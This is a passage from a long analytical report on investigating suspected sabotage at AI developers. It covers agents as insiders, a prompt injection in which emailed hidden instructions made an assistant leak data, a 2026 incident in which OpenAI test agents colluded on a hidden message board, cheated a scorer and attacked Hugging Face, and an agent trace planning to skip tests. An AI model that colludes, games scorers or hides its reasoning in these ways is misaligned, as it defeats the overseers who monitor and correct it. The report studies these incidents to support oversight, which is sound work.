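The second step assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent once the cause is known, so that careless engineers who edit at night without review are no more likely to delete logs than other careless engineers. This could easily be false, because an engineer who sees her unreviewed edit in the news has more reason to panic than one whose edit a colleague had approved. If panic raised her probability of deleting the logs from 0.02 to 0.2, the probability of sabotage would be about 35% and that of a careless change about 65%.

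Because of the same problem, the example counts "at night" and "without review" as one piece of evidence. If no reviewer works at night, a night-time edit will nearly always be made without review, so an investigator who counted the two facts separately would count much of the same evidence twice.

The result also depends on the starting probabilities. If the starting probability of sabotage were 5%, with the other two causes reduced in proportion, the night-time edit alone would raise it to about 31%. If it were 1%, the same edit would raise it to only about 8%. Nobody has published figures from AI developers to show which starting probability is closest to the truth.

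### When suspicion is strong enough

A company also has to decide how likely sabotage must be before it hands the case to security staff, and this depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Suppose missing a saboteur does 10 units of harm, through further damage and lost evidence, and wrongly treating honest staff as suspects does 2, through lost trust, damaged careers and less candid answers.

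If the probability of sabotage is p, leaving the case with the safety team has an expected loss of 10 × p. Handing it over has an expected loss of 2 × (1 − p), because handing it over causes a loss only if the staff were honest. Handing it over has the lower expected loss when 10p is greater than 2(1 − p), that is, when p is above 2/(10 + 2), or about 17%.

With these costs, deleted logs would be enough to hand the case to security staff, but a night-time edit without review would not, since it raises the probability of sabotage only to 15%. The result for the night-time edit is sensitive to the starting probability of sabotage. If that were 2.4% instead of 2%, the edit alone would cross the threshold, and no company could claim to know the figure that precisely. The result for deleted logs is much less sensitive to the assumptions, and the case would still go to security staff even if a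 careless engineer might delete them in a panic.

| Cost of missing sabotage | Cost of suspecting honest staff | Hand over above | Night-time edit without review (15%) | Deleted logs too (83%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 17% | Stay with safety | Hand over |
| 20 | 2 | 9% | Hand over | Hand over |
| 10 | 5 | 33% | Stay with safety | Hand over |
| 10 | 10 | 50% | Stay with safety | Hand over |
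| 10 | 60 | 86% | Stay with safety | Stay with safety |

Much of the disagreement between the security-first and testimony-first positions is about the size of these two harms. If the harm of missing sabotage were set at 100, the threshold would fall just below 2%, and security staff would handle every incident from the start. Someone who thinks one unfair inquiry can silence a team for years would choose a row near the bottom of the table, where even deleted logs aren't enough to bring in security staff.

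A company can also reduce the harm from a late handover. If it copies logs automatically, for example, a saboteur can destroy less evidence while the safety team is talking to people. Reducing that harm from 10 to 4 would double the threshold to 33%. Milder steps are justified at much lower levels of suspicion. Copying the logs might do honest staff a harm of 0.1. If it prevented the whole loss, which is optimistic, the threshold for copying would be about 1%, so the company should do it after every incident.

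The formula assumes that security staff always catch the saboteur. If they succeeded only half the time, a handover would prevent an average loss of 5 instead of 10, and the threshold would rise to 2/(5 + 2), or about 29%. The formula also leaves out the option of waiting an hour for another log to arrive, which will often be the best choice when the probability is close to the threshold.

### When an AI agent may have made the edit

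So far, the calculation assumes a person typed the sentence. But the engineer may have left an AI agent (a system that uses software tools to carry out tasks on its own) working overnight under her account, in which case the log would still show her name at 2 a.m.

The agent might have edited the prompt because the engineer told it to, in which case her intent matters as much as before. It might also have misread an innocent request, or an outsider might have planted an instruction in something it read. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) discusses EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant. An attacker could email hidden instructions that made the assistant reveal confidential data, without the user doing anything. A similar instruction in a bug report could lead a coding agent to change a chatbot's prompt, and the engineer might never have seen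 that instruction.

This possibility can change the calculation a great deal. Suppose the company starts with a 10% chance that an agent caused the incident although no employee meant harm, and lowers the probability of a process gap to 60% to compensate. Agents run at night and delete temporary files, so suppose that under this explanation the probability of a night-time edit without review is 0.3 and that of deleted logs is 0.2. After both pieces of evidence, sabotage and a faulty agent would each have a probability of about 45%. Sabotage would still be far above the 17% threshold, but the company would be much less justified in treating the engineer as the likely culprit.

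One proposal is to treat the agents themselves as insiders. Paul Martin, a specialist in personnel security, and Sarah Mercer of the Alan Turing Institute define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, argue that the definition works equally well for AI if "entity" replaces "person". They would assess an AI system on many of the same characteristics as an employee:

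- *Intentionality* is how far the harmful act was deliberate.
- *External influence* is how far someone outside directed it.
- *Covertness* is how well the insider hid it.
- *Timing* is whether the tendency to do harm arose before or after the organisation granted access.
- *Access* and *competence* limit how much harm the insider could do.

A shorter version, RUSI's *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, divides the safeguards into steps before an organisation trusts someone, steps while it trusts them, and the governance that supports both. For a coding agent, this could mean testing it before it gets access to the prompt tool, monitoring it afterwards, and naming a person responsible for what it does. Martin and Mercer could point to only a few known cases in 2025, before OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

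The proposal is most convincing on access. Martin and Mercer observe that employees tend to accumulate permissions as they change jobs, and that organisations often give AI systems very broad access from the start so that they can process a lot of data. Wrongly suspecting an agent also does much less harm than wrongly suspecting a person. A company that suspends an innocent agent for a day loses some work but doesn't damage anyone's career, so it can act on a far lower probability of harm. The agent needs its own account, though, because if it uses an engineer's login, suspending it also locks her out and makes her look like a suspect.

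The proposal is weaker on intent, the hardest thing to establish about people. Martin and Mercer say that an AI system's intent could refer to its design, its instructions, or behaviour that nobody planned. In their paper, they argue that misleading output from a language model does not show deceitful intent, because such models lack human-like awareness. The RUSI article, however, cites research which found that some models can already scheme, acting deceptively while hiding their objectives. Martin and Mercer also think it is unclear whether anyone could meaningfully hold an AI system responsible. An investigator may not need to resolve any of this to repair the system, but she does need to know whether a human wanted the result.

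For that, she needs more than an ordinary edit log. Ezell and colleagues set out what a developer should keep, and most of it would apply to the 2 a.m. case:

- The full text that went into the agent, including its system prompt, the engineer's request and any web pages or emails it read. This would show whether she asked for the edit or someone else planted the instruction.
- The agent's reasoning trace, which is the intermediate text that a model produces before it acts, together with every action it took.
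- Times, session identifiers, the exact version of the model, and settings such as the random seed.
- A record of recent changes to the model and its scaffolding, the software that passes text and commands between the model and its tools.
- How the agent got into the prompt tool, whether with the engineer's credentials, the developer's or an account it had created, and the state of the tool before and after.

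Reasoning traces can be very revealing. Ezell and colleagues mention an OpenAI evaluation in which an agent's trace showed its plan to cheat by skipping tests. They also warn that a trace does not always match the process that produced the action, and that penalising a model during training for reasoning about cheating can teach it to hide such behaviour. An investigator should therefore check a trace against what the agent did, much as they would a witness statement.

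These logs can contain users' private data, and keeping them costs money. Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers store complete logs for a default period, set a longer period from the start for agents doing risky work, and extend the period if an investigation needs more time. In 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. An agent that edits a live prompt for millions of users seems to need the longer period, because a company may not notice a subtle change within a month.

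Investigators can also rerun an incident with an agent, which they cannot do with an engineer. If they have the same model, inputs and settings, they can run it a hundred times and count how often the agent makes the edit. They can then remove the suspicious bug report and repeat the runs, much as xAI tested Grok's instructions in July. If the edit appears in 30 runs with the report and none without it, they have good evidence that the report caused the edit, though not of who wrote the report. The counts also give them an estimate to replace one of the invented probabilities.

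### What evidence would settle the question

Developers could test how well early evidence separates the three causes by reviewing closed incidents. They would record what investigators knew about each one after an hour, a day and three days, and what they eventually concluded. People who did not know the outcome would then try to sort the cases by cause using only the early evidence. The set would have to include incidents that never looked suspicious, unlike CERT's collection of proven insider cases.

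One company is unlikely to have enough cases of sabotage. If sabotage caused 2% of incidents, it would take about 1,000 incidents to find 20 examples, so developers would have to pool their records. Undetected sabotage would still be misclassified, probably as a process gap. Developers could partly correct for this with exercises in which a trusted employee secretly makes a harmful edit on a copy of the system and investigators who don't know the cause try to find it. The company would then know the true cause, though an employee acting under instructions may not behave like someone with a grudge.

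For the Grok incidents, much less would be enough. The edit record for 14 May would show whose account someone used and how that person got around the review. The review history for the 7 July update would show whether xAI skipped a check or never had one for that code. The February case still lacks the employee's account of whether anyone had said that prompt changes needed approval. An outside evaluator could examine all three without publishing a name, if the employees were willing to talk.

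## Whether investigating staff silences witnesses

Whether a company should hand a case to security staff depends partly on how much less people say once they feel suspected. The threshold calculation used an invented figure for that harm. The nearest thing to real evidence comes from OpenAI, which dismissed three safety researchers at the end of a leak investigation in autumn 2026. Two of them had helped investigate that summer how OpenAI's agents broke into another company.

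### The Hugging Face inquiry

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to test how well its agents could exploit software flaws. The agents ran in separate sandboxes, but *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that between 7 and 13 July about 1,200 of them used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, most often hoping to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it.

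OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, to examine what the agents had done. Two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, spent a total of six days working at OpenAI's offices, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which reprints the start of METR's report. They had planned to stay two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice, according to a reader's comment in the forum discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, was METR's technical contact, and his colleague Mikita Balesni worked on OpenAI's own investigation. On 26 August, METR and Redwood published a 91-page analysis and OpenAI published a 37-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI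 publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

METR's agreement with OpenAI covered only the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, not how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company was investigating itself. METR's report therefore explains much more about the agents than about the people running the tests, although Greenblatt thanked OpenAI for arranging conversations with staff.

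Those people had made decisions that mattered. The campaign group Not For Private Gain wrote in its *Sept 2026 update* (2026) that an OpenAI team noticed agents writing to each other on a message board as early as May but did not understand its significance. When the agents' activity crashed the service behind the board, OpenAI rebuilt it, which wiped the board as a side effect. A security investigator who knew only that the board was missing might have suspected a cover-up. The Texas congressman Greg Casar (2026) wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company's security systems flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July, and that evaluations continued both times.

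The agents' transcripts can't show who saw those alerts or why the tests went on. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on the company's report, notes that the report contained essentially none of its employees' reasoning. Anyone who wants to know will have to ask the staff, who must feel able to answer.

### The leak investigation

On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. A Wall Street Journal story, syndicated in the Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, gives the fullest account of what followed. Within weeks, an OpenAI official announced internally that the company was investigating the leak. Its security team called in Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang, a program manager on the safety team,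 among others.

Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Security officers asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their messages to Greenblatt to disappear. A week later OpenAI summoned all three to simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the dismissals to 1 October. OpenAI had found the hidden recorder in its conference room the day before the dismissals, after it had questioned the researchers.

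The investigators' interest in Greenblatt is understandable. During the summer he had drafted a proposal that AI companies avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning, and Balesni had posted a link to it in an internal Slack channel. By August Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information, and the three researchers deny being its source.

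This was a leak investigation, not an inquiry into who caused the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI has not accused the three of causing that incident in its published statements. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that when the company spoke to Fortune, it did not link the dismissals to the incident or to the researchers' communication with METR.

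### Two accounts of the dismissals

On 8 October the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety leadership. OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) reproduces in full. They said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". They did not say what the wider breach was. They added that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and would remain "extremely forgiving of our team making good-faith mistakes".

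The two sides disagree on four main points.

| | OpenAI | The researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Disappearing messages | Signal was not an approved channel, but using it was not the only reason for the dismissals | Company leaders cited the disappearing messages as a reason |
| Contact with outsiders | All three broke policy more than once, and not only in work with an outside evaluator | They never shared confidential information outside the company |
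| An executive's email | The access itself was not a problem | The company told Wang that it was dismissing her for repeatedly opening the executive's email |
| Reasons | Employment matters are generally private | They received no written explanation |

Korbak told the Journal that disappearing messages are basic security practice in Silicon Valley. If he is right, finding them is weak evidence of who leaked. As an invented example, suppose an investigator thinks there is a 5% chance that a particular researcher is the leaker, and that 90% of leakers would use disappearing messages. If 60% of honest researchers also use them, finding them raises the probability only to about 7%. If only 5% do, it rises to about 49%. OpenAI could have estimated the true share with an anonymous staff poll. Knowing when each researcher turned the setting on would also help, because doing so after the company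 announced the leak investigation would look much worse than having used it for years.

A company can still object to disappearing messages without treating their use as a sign of guilt. If staff use them to discuss an incident with an outside investigator, nobody can later check what they said. That would be a reason to require a channel that keeps records, and to tell Korbak about the requirement before METR's investigation began.

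Korbak has the more straightforward defence on contact with outsiders. He says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, and gave no details of what he had said or when. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote, according to Forlini. He had used both Signal and OpenAI's own Slack to reach Greenblatt, whom METR had contracted to help analyse the logs. Balesni says that OpenAI authorised him to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. The letter adds that the three coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

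OpenAI's position is consistent with all of this. Korbak could have had permission to talk to METR and still have told Greenblatt something outside METR's remit. Greenblatt was investigating one incident while campaigning on a different subject, and the suspected leak concerned the subject of his campaign. A message to him could have been testimony, advocacy, a disclosure of secrets, or some combination of these. OpenAI also had a genuine interest in protecting model designs. Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, had wanted to keep outside groups from seeing the company's intellectual property during the METR inquiry. Anthropic's later agreement with METR likewise bars staff from sharing model architectures. There is also a safety argument for secrecy here, since Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, worried about setting off an industry race to build models that nobody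 can monitor.

Wang's case is the best test of OpenAI's promise to forgive good-faith mistakes. She says the company gave her access to an executive's inbox for recruiting and never removed it, though she asked it to nearly a year before her dismissal. By her account, she opened a sensitive email by mistake in September, reported it immediately and told nobody what it said. On those facts, OpenAI's failure to remove the access was a process gap, and opening the email was a human error, for which David Marx would have a manager console her. OpenAI presumably believes something else happened. Its spokeswoman said the access itself was not a problem, which suggests the company objected to how Wang used it, but OpenAI has not said what use it objected to. If Wang's account is complete, she lost her job after reporting an honest mistake, which a just culture is supposed to prevent.

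OpenAI's silence about its reasons has an innocent explanation too. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Zvi mostly sides with the researchers but accepts that an employer may have legal, ethical and practical reasons to say little about a dismissal. These reasons would not obviously prevent OpenAI from giving the researchers a written explanation. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni has publicly invited OpenAI to do so and said he expected it would not, because he considers the stated reasons a pretext.

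According to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, he wrote after the Journal's story that part of him wished it had just been a badly run investigation, mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep after a difficult summer. The public evidence doesn't rule out a badly run investigation, a serious breach or a pretext.

### Why a leak inquiry affects safety testimony

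An engineer deciding whether to talk to an outside investigator will probably care less about what the company calls its security inquiries than about what happened to Korbak. He was the official contact for a safety investigation, and within weeks of its report, security staff were asking to see his messages to one of the investigators. OpenAI may have had a good reason that had nothing to do with METR. But his colleagues don't know the reason, so they can't tell whether it would also apply to them.

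Even a small risk of dismissal can strongly discourage witnesses, because the person who speaks bears nearly all of it. Suppose an engineer's job and unvested shares are worth $2 million to her, and she thinks a frank conversation with an evaluator carries a 0.1% chance of dismissal. Her expected loss is $2,000. If the dismissals raise her estimate to 1%, the expected loss rises to $20,000, and she still gains nothing personally from describing an alert that her team ignored.

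This also means that the dismissals could silence people even if they were fully justified. Reason's case for punishing the culpable few holds only when staff know what the punishment was for. If OpenAI had shown that someone sold model designs to a competitor, an honest engineer would have no reason to say less to METR. If she knows only that there was "a significant breach of trust", she may avoid outsiders altogether. The three researchers' letter asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with external safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess", and Zvi called those rules a key early test.

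### The Aschenbrenner dismissal

OpenAI had dismissed a safety researcher over an alleged leak before. In April 2024, Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that the company had dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov after an internal investigation, and said it was unclear what they had allegedly leaked. Aschenbrenner was on the "superalignment" team, which worked on how to keep a future superintelligent system under control, and Izmailov had spent time on the team.

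Aschenbrenner says he shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to Free Press Journal. He regards the leak as a pretext and thinks OpenAI fired him for raising the security concerns in his 2023 memo with the board. Zvi finds this credible and notes that, by Aschenbrenner's account, OpenAI told him explicitly which act it fired him for. *OpenAI 8 the right to warn* cautioned at the time that these details come from Aschenbrenner himself.

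There is at least one other possible motive for Aschenbrenner's dismissal. He apparently did not sign the letter in which 95% of OpenAI's staff demanded Altman's return after the board removed him in November 2023, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. This doesn't show that the missing signature counted against Aschenbrenner, but it is hard for outsiders to identify the cause of a dismissal when the employee had disagreed with management about several things.

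Both episodes involved safety researchers who had criticised OpenAI, an accusation about sharing information with outsiders, and findings that the company did not publish. Critics see a habit of getting rid of people who raise concerns. Another explanation is that safety researchers talk to outside researchers more than most employees do, so a strict information policy will catch more of them even if the company applies it fairly. Deciding between these explanations would require figures on how OpenAI treated product engineers who broke the same rules, which the company has not published.

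The 2026 case looks more likely than Aschenbrenner's to discourage testimony in one respect. Aschenbrenner says he knew what he had done to lose his job, so colleagues who believed him could work out what to avoid. The researchers in the 2026 case said they didn't know what they had done to lose theirs, and Korbak's outside contacts were part of an assignment the company had given him.

Transformer also cites a Washington Post report that the investigation into Altman's conduct, after which he rejoined the board in March 2024, gave employees no confidential way to share information. If so, the investigators may have missed evidence from staff who wanted to keep their jobs under Altman, although nobody can say how much.

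### How strong the evidence of a chilling effect is

The direct evidence is mainly what the dismissed researchers say their former colleagues told them. Korbak told the Journal that colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. Wang said staff were hearing vague internal rumours meant to discredit the three. These reports are second-hand and come from people in a dispute with the company. They could still be accurate, since frightened employees would be more likely to confide in a former colleague than in a reporter.

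The researchers' letter is more careful than some of the coverage. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* quotes them as "concerned" that communications about their dismissal have made colleagues afraid. They also say that before the dismissals, OpenAI had encouraged staff to disagree openly and draw on outside experts. That supports part of OpenAI's account, in which safety debates happen every day and are often highly critical.

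Some public behaviour before the dismissals also supports this. Zvi reproduces a post in which Korbak said he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and very happy that he was allowed to say so. Balesni had posted, while employed there, that he put the chance of AI killing everyone above 10%. More than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed a July letter calling for slower development, so Wang's signature alone can't explain why OpenAI dismissed her and not the others. None of this shows how people felt in October, but if OpenAI staff became quieter afterwards, the change would be easier to see than at a company where nobody had spoken up.

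Zvi notes that people at OpenAI had offered no comment on the case. Two former employees he quotes, Pamela Mishkin and Girish Sastry, were openly critical, and Mishkin predicted a chilling effect on dissent. Current staff may have kept quiet because they were afraid, because they thought the dismissals were fair, or because the company's lawyers had asked everybody to stay out of a personnel dispute.

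Evidence from other industries makes the effect plausible. Reports to Denmark's aviation authority halved after it could no longer keep them confidential. But in Sidney Dekker and Thomas Laursen's study, operators reported mainly because they felt they could make a difference, and OpenAI's staff may have had reasons to doubt that they could. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a congressional letter that says two employees warned executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. According to the letter, which cites The New York Times, the executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If staff now say less, they may fear dismissal, think that nobody listens, or both.

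The kind of speech that has declined also matters. A leak investigation is meant to make people more careful with secrets, so a fall in private Signal chats with outsiders would partly be a success for the company. A safety investigator would worry if staff stopped telling METR about mistakes or recording them in internal reviews. Korbak's remark covers both third parties and safety concerns, but no published evidence separates the two.

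The case also doesn't show the effect of questioning staff by itself, because the three researchers went through an interview, a phone inspection and a dismissal within about a week, and then a public dispute. The letter's complaints are mainly about the dismissals and how the company communicated them. According to the Journal, the security team also called in other employees, and their experience would tell us more about the effect of questioning. If those who kept their jobs are still willing to talk to evaluators, a company can probably investigate staff without silencing them, provided it handles the outcome better. If they are unwilling too, the interviews and phone inspections may do harm even when nobody loses a job.

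Events since October are only modest evidence about the researchers' fears. They had worried that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November OpenAI signed agreements for outside assessments with four organisations, including METR. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that under the new terms one assessor, Apollo Research, can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. Wang worried more narrowly that employees would be too afraid to tell auditors what was really going on, and an agreement between two organisations can't show whether she was right.

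The dismissals probably made some OpenAI staff more cautious with outsiders, based on the researchers' reports, the lack of stated reasons and the experience of other industries. The evidence that staff now tell internal safety investigators less is much weaker, and there is no public basis for estimating the size of any drop.

### Measuring the effect

OpenAI could learn a good deal by counting the safety concerns and incident reports staff filed each month before and after 1 October. Suppose staff filed 60 a month before and 45 a month after. If reports arrive independently, the difference between two such months has a standard deviation of about √(60 + 45), or 10, so a fall of 15 could easily be chance. Over four months on each side, the totals would be 240 and 180. The standard deviation of the difference would be about 20, so chance would rarely produce a fall of 60. A drop as steep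 as Denmark's, from 60 to 30, would be detectable within a month.

Even a clear fall in reports would not prove that people were afraid. In late September OpenAI paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, so staff had fewer agents to report on. The Hugging Face incident could have raised the count by making everyone more alert. The company could allow for some of this by dividing the number of reports by the hours its agents ran, and by comparing itself with a developer that had not recently dismissed safety staff. It should also check what the reports contain, because frightened people may file a report but leave out who approved the test.

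An anonymous survey would measure fear more directly. It would work best if an outside body ran it, because employees who fear their employer are unlikely to tell it so. The questions would have to cover each audience separately, for example by asking whether someone would fully describe a team's mistake to a manager, to an internal safety reviewer and to METR. Comparing people whom security staff had questioned with people who had only heard about the dismissals would help separate the effect of the investigation from that of its outcome. Unless OpenAI asked similar questions before the dismissals, a survey now could show how afraid staff are but not whether the dismissals made them so. Other developers could avoid this problem by running the survey before they next investigate their own employees.

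Whether the dismissals were fair is a separate question that needs different evidence. On 29 October, Casar and 19 other House Democrats asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and wanted answers by 13 November, according to Constantin. California sued the company that month over what the state called a loss of control of its models, and the lawsuit may reveal more evidence. Without publishing its findings, OpenAI could let someone both sides trust read the investigation file, hear the researchers' replies, and report whether the breach was serious and whether the company had punished similar breaches in the same way. If that person backed OpenAI, an honest engineer would have less reason to fear being dismissed for talking to METR.

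## Whether company rules and outside investigators can keep the inquiries apart

A company can try to reassure witnesses with written rules about what may happen to them. It can also let them talk to an outside evaluator, an independent organisation such as METR that a developer allows to examine its models, incidents or safety practices. METR can't fire an OpenAI engineer, so she may find it easier to tell METR about a skipped check. But she still works for OpenAI, so she needs to know whether it would treat the conversation as testimony or as a leak.

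### What developers promise in writing

Many of the public promises are in frontier safety frameworks, documents in which a developer explains how it will identify and control catastrophic risks from its models. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI among the companies that have published them.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process. For each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, the paper gives a score, the passages behind it and the reasoning, so a company can check any score it disputes.

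Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The median governance score was 20%, but a company that matched the best score on every governance criterion would have reached 75%. Much stronger written commitments therefore already exist, spread across different companies.

Risk culture is one of six headings under governance, alongside decision-making, advisory and challenge functions, audit, board oversight and transparency. A company could therefore raise its governance score by improving its audits, without promising anything to employees who speak up.

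Someone who runs neither of the two inquiries has to apply the handover rule, and a senior risk officer or an internal auditor might be suitable. The median governance score for having an executive risk officer was 0%. Anthropic scored 75%, and Microsoft, G42 and Cohere scored 25% each for mentioning a similar role without much detail. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit. A company might have such people without mentioning them in its framework, but then an engineer who reads the framework wouldn't know whom to approach.

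Stelling and colleagues also found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for major actions like pausing development. The engineer in the 2 a.m. case would learn very little from a promise to protect honest witnesses "as appropriate." Companies also have a legal reason to be vague. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although it is unclear what would count as a violation.

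The scores measure whether a commitment appears in a document, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that practice may differ. Staff may fear speaking up even if their company has promised never to retaliate, and a team with no written policy might talk freely because everyone trusts the manager. The scoring also involves judgement, and the benchmark behind it came partly from the same organisation, SaferAI. Companies revise their frameworks, so the 2025 scores may not describe current commitments.

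The frameworks deal with catastrophic risks, so they probably don't cover an unapproved political sentence in a chatbot's prompt. The benchmark does include security controls against model theft, which are relevant to insider risk, but a company can secure its weights without deciding how to question an engineer after an incident.

A confidentiality rule and a promise to protect people who speak up can also apply to the same conversation. An employee who tells an evaluator that a confidential design caused an incident is both raising a concern and disclosing sensitive information. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI said it had dismissed the three researchers for violating clear policies on sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns. An employee couldn't determine from that statement, or from a framework's score, how the company would treat her conversation with an evaluator.

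In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Independent evaluation is one of its four safety measures, but the accord does not specify how the reviews should work, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies and the evaluators have had to negotiate that themselves.

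### How evaluators got inside

METR used to insist that it was not an auditor, and it described its early work on GPT-4 and Claude, done under non-disclosure agreements, as informal pilots or research collaborations that provided no meaningful oversight. By October 2025 it was reviewing an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by the company's models. Anthropic supplied internal documents, written answers and interviews with what METR called key employees. These employees can explain how a safeguard is supposed to work, but they may not know that other staff ignore it.

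In early 2026 METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR thanked the developers for more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than earlier engagements had allowed.

OpenAI then worked more closely with outside evaluators. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. The researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that both had an escort on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the premises. The evaluators gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and unlike in some earlier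 evaluations, the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had redacted. They said they expected more transparency in future.

These terms protect OpenAI's secrets well, but they would work poorly for testimony about a colleague or manager, because an escort can see who talks to the visitor. An engineer who spoke up also couldn't tell from the published summary whether OpenAI had removed her point.

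Anthropic announced broader terms for METR on 15 October. Six METR staff received company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. The company told its employees they could share information with METR as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Customer data, material protected by attorney-client privilege and details of model architecture remain off limits.

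News reports differ slightly on what Anthropic told its staff about sharing information. Infobae says employees are allowed to share it, UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* says the company encourages them to, and Hindustan Times says they "should". A manager might ask a witness why she volunteered something embarrassing, and she would have a much better answer if the company had told her to share than if it had merely allowed it.

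Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. An evaluator needs this right because readers otherwise can't tell whether the company has trimmed a report.

METR has the highest of three tiers of access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest, where evaluators do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. An Anthropic employee would therefore need to know an evaluator's tier before deciding what to say.

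The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly, and disclose redactions and limits on access, according to CNA. Private interviews would go further than permission to share, because an employee who is allowed to talk to METR might still stay silent if her manager can see her go into the interview.

Privacy also depends on whom the evaluator interviews. Suppose 20 people work on the prompt team and METR interviews only the two who come forward. Anyone who notices the meetings can identify them both. If METR instead interviews all 20 for half an hour each, the interviews take ten hours, but attending one doesn't reveal who came forward. A published detail can still help identify a source if few people knew it. If a manager told three engineers to stop waking reviewers, a published sentence about the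 instruction would narrow the possible sources to those three and the manager. METR might have to leave it out until it found the same instruction in a message or heard it from someone else.

### The company still chooses its evaluator

Anthropic compared its arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison fits the access reviewers get, but a bank can't choose its regulator or end the examination because it dislikes the findings. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their reviewers. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know, explicitly or implicitly, that their privileged access comes at a cost.

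The report on the Hugging Face incident gives some evidence for her concern. METR and Redwood changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from OpenAI, which also redacted non-public information. They said that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed, and they stood by the findings. But they also disclosed that, when drafting and redacting, they took into account the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents. That is a reasonable concern for an evaluator that wants access to future incidents, but a witness who criticised an executive could reasonably worry that the evaluator would soften her evidence because of it.

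The investigators received a more complete set of transcripts only on their third visit, after they noticed gaps in the data and pointed them out. Gaps in testimony are harder to spot, because no log records what an employee who was never interviewed would have said.

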